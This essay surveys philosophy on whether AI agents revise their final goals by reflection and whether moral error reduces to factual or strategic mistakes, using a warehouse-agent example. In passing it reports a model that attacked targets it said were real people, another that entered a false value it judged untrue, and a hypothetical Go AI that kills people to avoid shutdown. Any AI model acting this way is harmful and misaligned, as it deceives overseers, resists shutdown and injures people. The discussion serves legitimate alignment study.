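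Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. If that belief had fully explained the attacks, they would have rested on a factual error. But the model also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A false belief could explain those attacks only if the model believed one thing when it answered and another when it acted.

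## Revising final goals by reflection

Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, starts out wanting money and ends up wanting to spread good cheer. Most readers think he has learned something. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, asks how he could have if money was his final goal.

A blow to the head might also have changed Scrooge's goals, perhaps even for the better, but we wouldn't call that learning. Learning requires a standard for measuring error. If Scrooge gave up money because it fell short of some standard, such as making him happy, then happiness was his final goal all along and money was only a means to it. If he gave it up for no such reason, the change was arbitrary. Petersen had already described this puzzle in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) and called it Hume's dilemma. It is a short version of the regress of evaluators, since it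 ends at whatever standard is the real final goal.

### Coherence as a test of goals

Petersen's answer starts from the fact that most goals are vague. Suppose the warehouse agent's goal is to shelve parcels, and nobody has told it whether a crushed parcel counts. It also has the goal of filling customers' orders, and it knows that customers return crushed goods. Counting crushed parcels would give it a higher score but conflict with filling orders. The agent can look for the reading of its goal that fits best with everything else it believes and wants. Philosophers called specificationists think people reason about their final goals in this way, by making vague ones more definite.

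The standard here is coherence. The agent may revise any belief or goal if doing so removes enough conflict elsewhere. Petersen compares this to planning the tables at a wedding. The planner gives each pair of guests a number for how well they get on, then looks for the arrangement with the highest total.

The result depends on the weights. Petersen tells the story of Howard Raiffa, an expert on decision theory who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. With scores that Petersen made up for illustration, either choice can win:

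| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

Petersen thinks people fret over such choices because they believe one combination really is better for them. He takes this to suggest that they have a further, vaguer goal, such as happiness, which they are trying to specify.

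One might object that coherence is now the further standard, and so the real final goal. In 2016, Petersen replied that coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal. By 2020, he accepted that one could call it the agent's true, fixed and unlearnable final goal. This concession is damaging, because an agent can become more coherent by giving up whatever it finds hard to achieve. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", as when someone who can't reach some grapes decides they were probably sour. A warehouse agent whose only goal was coherence could adopt the goal of having its robots parked, and then park them. Petersen answers that no agent could seek coherence alone, because it has to satisfy goals it already has, but then the outcome depends on what those goals are.

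An agent with a single simple goal may have no conflicts for reflection to find. Suppose the agent wants as many parcels per hour as possible, and a parcel is any box whose barcode the shelf scanner reads, so crushed boxes clearly count. The agent knows that fast driving injures people, but it has no other goal that damaging boxes or injuring people would conflict with. It can therefore coherently pursue 130 parcels an hour while regularly injuring people. Petersen similarly concedes that his argument would offer no protection if someone could specify a paperclip by its alloy, shape and size, and if maximising the number of such objects were enough of a goal for a superintelligence.

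### From coherence to ethics

Petersen hoped that coherence would lead agents with more complicated goals towards ethics. Part of his argument uses Hortense, an imaginary woman whom the philosopher Sharon Street based on a case of Derek Parfit's. Hortense does not care about pain on any future Tuesday, so she books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. But she knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. Her plans are incoherent because they require her to work against her own later self.

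An agent made of software can copy itself, so Petersen sees no sharp line between its future self and its descendants. He also sees no sharp line between the agent and the people who designed it. He concludes that an agent still working out what its goal means would consult its designers' purposes, then other people's, and eventually look for coherence among everyone's goals. Petersen considers this close to ethical reasoning. He put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%.

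The step from the agent to its designers is the weakest. People can learn that natural selection shaped them to reproduce without concluding that they should want as many children as possible. Petersen himself denies in the later paper that reproduction is our one true final goal. An agent could similarly know what its designers wanted and regard that as merely a fact about its origins.

Coherent goals can also be cruel. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out that a thoroughly coherent Caligula, who seeks to maximise suffering, seems possible. Checking for coherence can expose Hortense's goals because they defeat one another, but it would not expose Caligula's, which all support one another.

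### When new knowledge leaves a goal undefined

A single-goal agent might still have to reconsider its goal if it learned that the world does not contain the things the goal refers to. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world, and its utility function assigns a number to each of those states. If the agent adopts a better model with different states, the function may no longer apply to anything.

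His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may have no clearly defined atoms in it. The agent can't plan until it has translated its goal into the terms of the new model.

De Blanc proposes a way of translating. For each state s in the new model, let φ(o | s) be the degree to which s corresponds to a state o in the old one, with the degrees adding up to 1. The new utility function is then:

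U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o)

He looks for the φ, together with a translation in the other direction, that lets each model predict the other's observations and results of actions as closely as possible. He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The translation matched each end with its old counterpart and divided the new middle square about equally between old squares 2 and 3. The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as one would hope.

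The same corridor is much harder to handle if the agent had wanted to stand on old square 2. De Blanc's translation gives new square 2 a utility of 1 and new square 3 about 0.5, so the agent goes to new square 2. But old square 2 was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end, and in the longer corridor those positions are squares 2 and 3. Square 2 is correct if the point was to stand next to a heater at the left end, but square 3 is correct if the point was to stand where a camera at the right end is in focus. The agent can't work out which of these mattered from the length of the corridor.

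The warehouse agent could face the same problem. Suppose its model has always treated a parcel as one box for one customer, and it now learns that some boxes contain orders for two customers. The old category has split into boxes and orders. In the next hour it can shelve either 100 single boxes or 70 double ones:

| Plan | Boxes | Orders | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 single boxes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
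| 70 double boxes | 70 | 140 | 105 |

The single boxes are better if "parcel" means a box, and the double boxes are better if it means an order. Weighting the two interpretations equally slightly favours the double boxes, but giving the box interpretation a weight of 0.7 favours the single boxes by 100 to 91. The agent already knows what is in every box, so more facts about boxes won't help. It could ask what the designer meant, but it would need a reason to defer to the answer, and external reference was supposed to provide that reason. The designer may also never have thought about double boxes.

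One could avoid such crises by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. The utility functions in the goal preservation theorem are similar, since they depend on actions and observations. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about what happens in the world, and an agent that cares only about a signal may manipulate it.

A crisis can therefore make an agent revise its goal without being told to. But the new goal isn't necessarily better, and neither reading of "parcel" takes injuries into account.

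### Must a growing understanding change the goal?

Totschnig (2020) argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* that no goal is safe from such changes if the agent keeps learning about the world in general. He thinks even Petersen's precisely specified paperclip is open to reinterpretation, because technical terms depend on scientific theories. For example, the definition of a metre refers to light, a vacuum and a second. If the theories behind these terms turned out to be confused, the agent would have to reinterpret the goal or abandon it.

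Totschnig compares an agent interpreting its goal to someone receiving an old instruction about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. We could read the instruction as its writers meant it, but then nobody could carry it out, or we could try to work out what they would have wanted had they known modern chemistry. Lawyers have long had a similar dispute about how to read old constitutions. Totschnig concludes that designers can't predict what an advanced agent will take its goal to mean, even if the words never change.

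This argument is convincing as a warning, but it does not show that the changes would be large. When chemists gave up the phlogiston theory, they still knew what it meant to put out a fire. Similarly, a better theory of matter might leave the warehouse agent's count of barcode scans almost unchanged.

Totschnig's other, more ambitious argument is that a general intelligence would understand what goals are, and would know that a goal has force only if it serves some higher value. Such an agent would adopt goals that seemed valid in light of values it recognised, rather than pursue a goal just because someone had installed it. But a final goal serves nothing higher, so Totschnig is in effect denying that a general intelligence could have one, which is the point in dispute.

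In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply published alongside the article, Dennis (2020) agrees that artificial agents may well change their goals, but for more mundane reasons. No agent has a perfect model of the world, so one that would never knowingly change its utility function might still do so by mistake. Many agents also do not simply maximise expected utility. They may settle for a good enough action when time is short, avoid risky actions, or follow rules that override expected utility. Dennis finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence with a rigid idea of a paperclip, but she doubts that this proves one is impossible.

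Dennis also questions whether an agent needs to change its final goal to be fully autonomous. Suppose an agent's fixed goal is to serve humanity, and it makes paperclips until there are enough, then turns to something more useful. Most people would call this agent autonomous, even though its final goal never changes. On Dennis's account, some changes of goal are mistakes or side effects of shortcuts, and others are changes of means. None requires the agent to discover that its final goal was wrong.

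### Could a general intelligence fail to reflect?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine a common argument that AI could destroy humanity, which combines the claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control with the orthogonality thesis. They think the two claims are plausible only for different kinds of intelligence. Instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given goal, may well be compatible with any goal. But to escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them.

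Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, much improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. In the usual stories, such a system realises that it can't win if someone turns it off and that killing everyone would improve its chances, so it is already thinking about power supplies and people as well as the board. Yet in the same stories it never realises that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. They ask why a system that can work out what is relevant to winning would stop before asking whether winning matters.

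They list four ways to defend the usual story, and the mathematician Olle Häggström answers them one by one. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives these verdicts:

| Possible defence | Häggström's verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent can't reflect on its goals | False, since a superintelligence can do any reasoning that humans can |
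| It can reflect but does not | Uncertain; it would probably reflect sometimes, and its design may affect how often |
| It reflects but does not revise its goals | True except in special situations |
| It revises its goals but does not act on them | False, since an agent's goals are whatever it acts towards |

His case depends on the third defence. He supports it with the usual argument for goal preservation, that an agent wondering whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips still judges both goals by how many paperclips would result. The special situations are bargains and threats, such as the regulator's threat to close the warehouse.

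Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a statement from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it is too intelligent to believe it. Likewise, the Go player can consider whether killing everyone has negative utility. If "utility" means games won, the player will correctly conclude that killing everyone does not have negative utility.

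This answers the charge of arbitrariness. The Go player thinks about power supplies because they affect whether it wins. It can also think about ethics, but ethics gives it no reason to stop playing. Müller and Cannon are right that a dangerous agent could examine its goals, but they do not show what standard it would use, so Petersen's puzzle applies to their argument.

Häggström admits a weakness in his argument, which assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips. If there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and feel compelled to follow, no such agent could keep that goal. He doubts that such truths exist, but accepts that he can't rule them out without some circularity. His answer to the fourth defence is also less complete than it seems. By his definition, the OLMo-3 model that judged the honest waiting time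 correct but entered a false one had whatever goal it acted on. This doesn't explain why the model didn't act on its judgement.

### Settling on the wrong values

An agent that revises its final goals by reflection will presumably stop when it no longer wants to change anything, a state known as reflective stability. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Armstrong objects that reflective stability depends only on the agent's opinion of itself. The process starts from the agent's original values, but nothing requires the final ones to resemble them. He gives the example of someone trying to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom. Balancing the two is difficult, and dropping one removes the difficulty. The person then feels no conflict, so nothing prompts them to restore the lost value.

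Small errors therefore add up in one direction. Suppose each round of reflection has a 1% chance of wrongly deleting the warehouse agent's concern about injuries, and a deleted concern never returns. The concern then has a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds and a 5% chance of surviving 300. The longer the agent reflects, the more likely it is to lose the concern, and once it has, it will approve of the result.

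Armstrong suggests reducing errors in the process, specifying more of the right values beforehand, staying close to the starting point, or learning to recognise bad stopping points. One commenter proposed forbidding any change that makes the agent's morality simpler. Another replied that this could block improvements, because someone who stops applying different moral rules to different races also ends up with a simpler morality.

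### Do many starting points lead to similar values?

Some hope that reflection will instead tend to correct errors. A process's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which it reaches the same end, as a ball released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. Christiano has argued that correctability has a broad basin, so an agent that starts out roughly correctable would tend to become more so. An agent that knows its overseer's preferences only roughly still knows that the overseer would want it to learn them better, so it tries to do so.

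*A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, a post discussing this argument, points out that overseers may have distorted values. They may give too much weight to a current ideology, avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, or admire people for being certain. An agent that learned such preferences perfectly would help preserve them. The human and AI together would end up with good values only if those values also had a broad basin of attraction around them.

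A commenter on the post guessed that the basin is very wide in some directions and very narrow in others. Reflection could correct itself if it removed mistakes faster than it introduced them, which might be possible for an agent with sound general principles of thinking. The warehouse example illustrates both directions. Suppose the right weight for injuries is 1, and each round of reflection multiplies a weight that is too low by 1.5. An agent that starts at 0.1 reaches the right weight in six rounds, and one that starts at 0.01 needs twelve. An agent that starts at 0 stays at 0, for the same reason that evidence cannot raise a prior probability of zero.

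Häggström, crediting Armstrong, says the disagreement is about how many final goals an agent could settle on after reflection. It could settle on almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis holds for agents that reflect, but on only one if reflection always leads to an objective morality. There could also be a moderate number of such goals, in which case designers would need to give an agent initial goals from which reflection leads to a good one.

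Researchers could investigate this by giving many copies of an agent different values, letting them all reflect by the same method, and measuring whether their values grow more alike. They could also delete a value partway through and see whether it comes back. If copies with small errors recovered and copies with a missing value did not, both Armstrong's worry and the contrary hope would be partly right.

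*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) provides a little evidence of this kind. It examined 54 runs in which language models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts. For each pair of final prompts, it measured overlap as the number of value-related word families found in both prompts divided by the number found in either. The average overlap was 0.587 for runs of the same model and 0.476 for runs of different models. The choice of model therefore seems to have affected the final prompt, although prompts from different models still overlapped considerably. But the words in a prompt are a poor guide to what a model pursues, and the matching method also picked up unrelated words.

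Even complete agreement would not show that the agents had found the right values, because agents trained on similar text could all share the same mistake. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay about the long-term future, therefore requires convergence to be widespread, accurate and motivating. The experiments could show whether convergence is widespread, and observing the agents' behavior could show whether it motivates them. Testing its accuracy would require a standard of right and wrong that does not come from the agents' own reflection. Whether such a standard exists, and whether facts could supply it, depends on what kind of mistake a moral error is.

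## Moral error as a mistake about facts or means

David Hume thought that facts alone could not supply such a standard, because a final goal cannot be true or false. If he was right, anyone who thinks the warehouse designer was mistaken to accept injuries for the sake of twelve parcels an hour has to find a false belief or a poor choice of means behind that decision. Several philosophers have tried to show that moral errors are mistakes of one of these two kinds.

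### Hume's two kinds of unreasonable passion

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that a passion, his word for desires as well as emotions, does not represent anything. He wrote that his anger no more refers to some other object than his thirst or his height does. A belief conflicts with the truth when it fails to match what it represents, so a passion, which represents nothing, can't conflict with the truth.

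Hume allowed that a passion can be called unreasonable in two cases. The first is when it depends on a false belief that something exists, such as fear of a burglar when there is no burglar. The second is when a person acting on a passion chooses means that won't achieve the end, because he is mistaken about causes and effects. Even in these cases, Hume thought the error lies in the judgment and not in the passion. Someone who longs for a fruit because he expects it to taste good will stop longing for it when he learns that it doesn't.

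Reason can't condemn a passion that involves no mistake about facts or means. In Hume's example, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

Hume lists only two kinds of error, and both involve false belief, since choosing bad means comes from a mistake about causes and effects. The warehouse planner that sends robots past the loading dock has no false belief, because the shorter route is on its map and the long route does reach the shelf. Hume does not say what is wrong with this choice. He even says that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer what one knows to be one's own lesser good.

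### What a better-informed self would want

Peter Railton accepts much of this. He thinks people's reasons for action depend on their ends, but he also thinks there are facts about what is good for them, which they can get wrong. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes Lonnie, who feels ill while travelling abroad and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while clear liquids would help.

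Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, an improved Lonnie who knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and reasons perfectly about means. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's place, which differs from what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself as he is. For example, Lonnie-Plus doesn't want more information because he already has it all, but Lonnie could use some. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for Lonnie and Lonnie's craving is mistaken.

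Clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his dehydration and digestion. Lonnie-Plus takes all of these facts into account, but his opinion isn't what makes the liquids good. Railton compares it to a physicist's estimate of how fast a lump of uranium will decay. A fully informed physicist will give the right figure, but the figure is right because of the uranium. Railton's view is a form of naturalist realism, which holds that there are facts about value and that they consist of ordinary natural facts.

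Hume could say much the same about the milk, which Lonnie wants partly as a means of feeling better. But Railton's definition also covers things people want for their own sake. If a fully informed version of a miser would want the miser to care less about money, the miser is wrong about his own good even if money is his final goal.

People can correct such mistakes without understanding them. In Railton's story, Lonnie drinks the milk, feels worse, then happens to buy a bottle of 7-Up because the sign looks familiar. He feels better, and after several trips he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, though he may never learn why they help. Railton expects such trial and error to bring people's wants somewhat closer to their interests. But it is unreliable, and he thinks people often go their whole lives without recognising some of their most basic interests.

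Railton acknowledges that giving people full information could alter the wants it is meant to reveal, just as some instruments disturb what they measure. He also accepts that a fully informed person could have an interest in something cruel. He would call such a thing good for that person but not morally good.

### From one person's good to what is right

Railton moves from a person's good to morality by counting everyone's interests equally. On his account, an action is morally right to the extent that people with full and vivid information would rationally approve of it from that point of view. The designer's policy is then wrong if the injuries matter more to the staff than the extra parcels matter to everyone who benefits from them. Whether they do is a factual question, but it is hard to answer because it requires comparing different people's interests.

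Railton sees nothing strange in a fact that contains an "ought". Someone might explain a roof's collapse by saying that the rafters ought to have been thicker. This means that a roof of that design needs thicker rafters to bear the snow that fell on it, and an engineer can check that claim. A moral "ought" is similar, except that the standard is the interests of everyone affected rather than whether a roof stays up.

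Societies can also learn from their failures. When a social arrangement gives too little weight to a group's interests, that group is likely to become discontented and, if it can organise, to press for change. Railton's examples are revolts against feudal estates and campaigns for the vote. He predicts that societies will reach fairly good rules earliest where almost anyone could harm almost anyone else, as with theft and violence, and much later where power is very unequal. He does not claim that history always moves in the right direction, and points out that plantation slavery in the New World lasted for hundreds of years.

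One can still ask why everyone's interests should count equally. Railton presents equal counting as a proposed definition of moral rightness and says that definitions can't be proved, only judged by how well they work. He also accepts that some people will have no reason to care about what is right in this sense. His example is Hume's sensible knave, who breaks promises whenever it suits him. Railton's knave understands justice perfectly well, agrees that his attitude is unjust, and asks, "But what is that to me?"

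According to Railton, the knave can say this without misunderstanding anything. He ought to behave better, because "ought" refers to an impartial standard that applies to him whatever he wants, but behaving better might not serve any of his ends. The designer may be in the same position. He has made a factual error if he believes his policy is right, but if he knows it is wrong and doesn't care, he has no false belief to correct. Railton's theory therefore explains how people can be wrong about morality, but it doesn't show that valuing the wrong things is a mistake about facts.

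### Do moral facts explain any observations?

Gilbert Harman doubted that observation could support even the first kind of moral belief. *Ethics and observation* (Harman, 1977) compares two immediate judgments. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." Someone else turns a corner, sees children set fire to a cat, and thinks this is wrong.

The best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a proton, which caused the trail the physicist saw. If the physicist's training and expectations could have explained the thought equally well, the thought would not have been evidence of a proton. To explain the observer's thought that burning the cat is wrong, we need the cat, the fire and the observer's moral upbringing, but whether burning the cat really is wrong seems irrelevant. Even if the children burned the cat because it was wrong, their belief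 that it was wrong is what explains their behaviour.

Harman allows that people can test moral principles in some sense. One example is the principle that it is always better for one person to die than five. This seems right when a doctor can treat either one badly injured patient or five others. It seems clearly wrong when the doctor could save five patients by cutting up a healthy man for his organs. The second case counts against the principle, but tests it only against our feelings about an imagined example.

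He also considers whether ethics might resemble mathematics. Nobody can observe numbers either, but scientists need mathematics to explain what they observe, so their observations support it indirectly. Scientists never seem to need purely moral assumptions in the same way.

In Bayesian terms, Harman's claim is that the observer would be equally likely to think "that's wrong" whether or not the act was wrong. If so, the thought is no evidence either way. Harman presents this as a problem for ethics, not a proof that there are no moral facts. In his next chapter, he says that requiring every hypothesis to explain an observation is too strong, since we can have evidence about the average American even though the average American explains nothing about any particular American.

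Nicholas Sturgeon replied with a test, quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout. If an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would have been the same even if the assumption had been false. But if the children had not been doing wrong, the observer presumably would not have thought they were, because they would have been doing something else, such as stroking the cat. Sturgeon similarly argued that Hitler would not have ordered the Holocaust if he had not been morally depraved.

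We could also apply the test by keeping the cat, the fire and the pain the same and supposing only that causing such pain is not wrong. The observer would then have had the same thought, as Harman claimed. But Sturgeon argued that the physicist does no better on a comparable test. If current physics were mistaken and something other than a proton had made the trail, a physicist trained in that theory would still have thought, "There goes a proton."

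Sturgeon's reply shows that Harman can't dismiss moral explanations just by assuming that our moral views might be false. It doesn't show that they are true, because his test is too easy to pass. Suppose someone thinks an act is wrong whenever it angers the ancestors, and that cruelty always angers them. That person can say that if the ancestors had not been angry, the children would not have been burning the cat, and nobody would have condemned them. Sinclair raises the separate problem that expressivists, who hold that moral judgments express attitudes, can also accept explanations like the one about Hitler, so such explanations can't settle whether moral judgments describe facts.

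Railton's account of unrest may be a better answer to Harman. Suppose everyone in a society believes it is just, but the society neglects one group's interests, and morale in that group falls. Beliefs about injustice can't explain the fall, because nobody has them yet. A critic could object that the neglected interests explain everything and the word "unjust" adds nothing. But if injustice consists of such neglect, the critic's explanation already includes injustice. Railton points out that chemists still explain reactions by valence, the capacity of atoms to form bonds, even though physics can explain valence. The fall in morale can't show, however, that injustice does consist of neglected interests.

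### Morality as a computation

In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that a person can be wrong about what their own morality implies. He describes that morality as a computation, or an "idealized abstract dynamic", whose results the person does not automatically know. Similarly, someone who knows how to multiply can still be wrong about 37 × 48, and a few lines can describe a six-state machine that would print more than 10¹⁴³⁹ symbols before stopping.

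In Yudkowsky's example, Bob believes that abortion is wrong, and there are several ways in which he could be mistaken.

The simplest mistake is a false belief about fetuses. Bob may think that they are aware of the outside world when they are not. Correcting this belief might change his view of abortion, but only by changing what he thinks abortion does. His final values would stay the same, as would those of the man who wrongly thought penicillin would harm his sister.

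Bob might also be confused about what makes something a person. Perhaps he chose "the beginning of life" as the dividing line without understanding consciousness, and would have drawn the line elsewhere if he had understood it. Learning more would then change the general principles Bob states, including those about what matters for its own sake. Yudkowsky compares such principles to bad generalisations, which Bob adopted because he had never come across the arguments against them.

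A third mistake is harder for Bob to notice. Suppose he had a Christian upbringing and no longer thinks it should influence his moral judgments, but it still does. In invented numbers, the considerations he accepts come to 6 in favour of permitting abortion and 5 against, but his upbringing adds 2 to the case against without his noticing. With the total now 7 against and 6 in favour, he concludes that abortion is wrong, when by his own rules he should have concluded that it isn't.

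Finally, Bob may be wrong about what morality is. If he thinks the word of God determines moral truth and the Bible prohibits abortion, he will accept a whole set of moral rules on that basis. Yudkowsky thinks that if Bob understood the universe accurately, he would no longer have this basis and would stop adding such rules to his moral beliefs.

In each case, Bob could in principle discover his mistake by learning more about fetuses, consciousness, his own mind or the universe. But in the case of the upbringing, whether he is mistaken depends on which influences belong to the computation. If Bob thought his upbringing was a good guide, the extra 2 points would be part of his morality and 7 against 6 would be the correct result. Yudkowsky says that he and the economist Robin Hanson disagree about how far to take Bob's word in such cases. In a comment on Yudkowsky's next post, *Abstracted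 Idealized Dynamics*, someone asked what determines which computation a person is referring to, and suggested that the facts may allow many answers. Armstrong and Mindermann later proved a similar result, that the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and mistakes.

### Can Bob and Sally disagree?

Yudkowsky was answering an objection from the philosopher Richard Chappell. Suppose Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. If Bob means that his own morality prohibits abortion and Sally means that hers doesn't, both statements could be true. But Bob and Sally obviously disagree, so Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky was not describing morality.

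Moral disagreement is an old problem for theories that base morality on the speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) traces the problem to G. E. Moore, who in 1912 raised it against the simple view that moral statements report the speaker's attitudes. If Jane says that she disapproves of eating meat and Eric says that he doesn't, they have not contradicted each other.

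Yudkowsky replied that a disagreement requires a common subject and the possibility of error. Bob can be wrong because he has no direct access to the results of his own morality. He and Sally have a common subject if their moralities are similar enough to give the same answer about abortion when worked out correctly. Each expects that most people, including the other, would agree with them after hearing the same facts and arguments, so at least one of them is mistaken.

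If Bob and Sally's moralities were too different for this, they would only have thought they disagreed. Yudkowsky accepts this consequence, and says that a machine that maximises paperclips and one that maximises pencils do different things but have nothing to disagree about. But he considers it extreme to claim that another person's morality is that different from ours. Even a psychopath shares our morality in the relevant sense if, when fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care about others.

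In the comments, Chappell explained that he had meant a case in which Bob's morality really prohibits abortion and Sally's really permits it. He thinks the two would still disagree, even if no argument could move either of them. In his view, morality consists of standards that all fully reasonable agents share, and Bob can fall short of them even if he is too stubborn ever to recognise it.

Another commenter asked why a pencil maximiser with a superhuman understanding of ethics would not count as fully reasonable. Chappell answered that reasonableness involves more than choosing good means and updating beliefs correctly. He thinks we would rightly call an agent with absurd prior probabilities unreasonable, even if it applied Bayes' rule perfectly. In his view, nothing more basic explains why some ways of thinking are reasonable and others are not. This is a fair point about beliefs, but Yudkowsky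 could accept it and still ask why a goal such as making pencils would be unreasonable.

It matters, then, how similar people's moralities are. Many moral disputes, like the one over banning guns, do depend on nonmoral facts. But in a 1954 study described in the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, the philosopher Richard Brandt concluded that some differences in basic moral attitudes between the Hopi and white Americans did not come from different factual beliefs. Such studies can't settle the question, because philosophers don't agree on what the ideal conditions for moral thinking are, and nobody has observed people in them.

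Even if all humans share one morality, Yudkowsky's theory treats only some moral failures as errors. Bob is mistaken because he is trying to do what is right and has miscalculated. A paperclip maximiser may do terrible things by human standards, but it has not miscalculated. The warehouse agent, whose final goal is parcels per hour, is more like the paperclip maximiser than like Bob.

### Moral knowledge by conjecture and criticism

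In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that moral knowledge grows in the same way as scientific knowledge: people guess at explanations, criticise them, and keep those that survive. He does not think it has to come from a person's existing values. He agrees with Hume that one can't deduce what ought to be from what is. But one can't deduce a scientific theory from observations either, and scientists still make progress by finding fault with bad theories.

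Facts can help criticize moral claims. Deutsch imagines an enslaved person in nineteenth-century America writing a bestselling book. The book would not logically refute the claim that Providence intended black people to be slaves, but it would ruin the explanation many people gave for that claim, which depended on false beliefs about what black people could do. Someone who gives up the explanation needs another reason to support slavery, and may not find one.

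In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who took Hume's side, discussed whether a machine with general intelligence would accept the goals people gave it. Deutsch said a creative system has to be able to change its values. In 1900, nobody looking for new ways to generate electricity would have expected the answer to involve uranium, yet a machine that could not think about uranium would eventually have got stuck. He thinks a machine confined to the morality its makers gave it would also reach a dead end. Pinker asked why a system that needs unlimited knowledge should also need unlimited goals, when even a thermostat has a goal. Deutsch replied that a thermostat isn't creative.

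This doesn't answer Pinker's question. Deutsch's example was a system that has to choose between steam, electrochemistry and solar power. It would certainly need to revise its opinion of each, but these are all ways of generating electricity, so it could change its mind about every one of them while its final goal stayed the same.

Another, deeper objection is that moral criticism may not work unless people already share some values. If the agent believes that a shelf can bear 400 kilograms, the shelf can collapse regardless of what anyone wants. But suppose the designer conjectures that injuries are acceptable for the sake of speed. Workers' injuries count against that conjecture only if they matter, which is the point in dispute. The slaveholders in Deutsch's example gave a factual explanation that a book could undermine, but the designer has not offered one.

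Deutsch can reply that science has no foundations either, since every test depends on assumptions that someone could question. Railton similarly says that evidence can't force people to accept a scientific theory if they don't care about having accurate beliefs. This is true, but if people ignore the evidence about the shelf, their parcels will still fall, whereas the designer can ignore criticism of his values and have a warehouse that works exactly as he wants.

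### Immorality as a bad strategy

If the designer has no relevant false beliefs, he may still have chosen poor means to his own ends. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argues that being moral is a good strategy even for people who care only about their own goals. His argument begins with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows what one player receives:

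| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Gauthier suggests that a player should choose a disposition, not just a move. A "straightforward maximiser" always makes the move that benefits it most. A "constrained maximiser" cooperates with others who have the same disposition and defects against everyone else. If players can tell which kind they are facing, two constrained maximisers receive 3 each, while a straightforward maximiser never receives more than 1 because nobody will cooperate with it. Players who want as much as possible should therefore become constrained maximisers,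 and refusing to cooperate with them is an efficiency error.

Real people can read each other's dispositions only imperfectly. Suppose a share r of the population consists of constrained maximisers. Two of them recognise each other with probability p and otherwise both defect. A straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one with probability q. With the payoffs above, the expected results are:

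- Constrained: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q
- Straightforward: 1 + 4rq

If p is 0.9, the better disposition depends on how common cooperators are and how easy they are to fool:

| Share of cooperators (r) | Chance of being fooled (q) | Constrained | Straightforward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 1.80 | 1.40 |
| 50% | 40% | 1.70 | 1.80 |
| 10% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Cooperation is beneficial in the first case but not in the other two, because cheats succeed too often in the second and there are too few cooperators to meet in the third. So whether being a cheat is a mistake depends on the neighbours.

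Choosing a disposition also differs from acting on it. Once the other player has committed to cooperating, defecting still yields 5 instead of 3. Gauthier holds that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Derek Parfit disagreed, arguing that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally. For example, someone might deter attackers by becoming the kind of person who takes revenge whatever the consequences, but taking revenge would still be irrational if the deterrent failed.

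### An agent with nothing to gain

Gauthier's argument depends on each side being able to gain from the other. In the original game, the constrained maximiser does well because 3 is more than 1. Suppose the designer's night staff have nowhere else to work and little power to resist. If he drives the robots carefully and the staff work willingly, he gets 3. If he drives them fast and the staff become as uncooperative as they dare, he gets 4. A disposition to cooperate with the staff would then leave him with 1 less, even if everyone knew everyone else's disposition.

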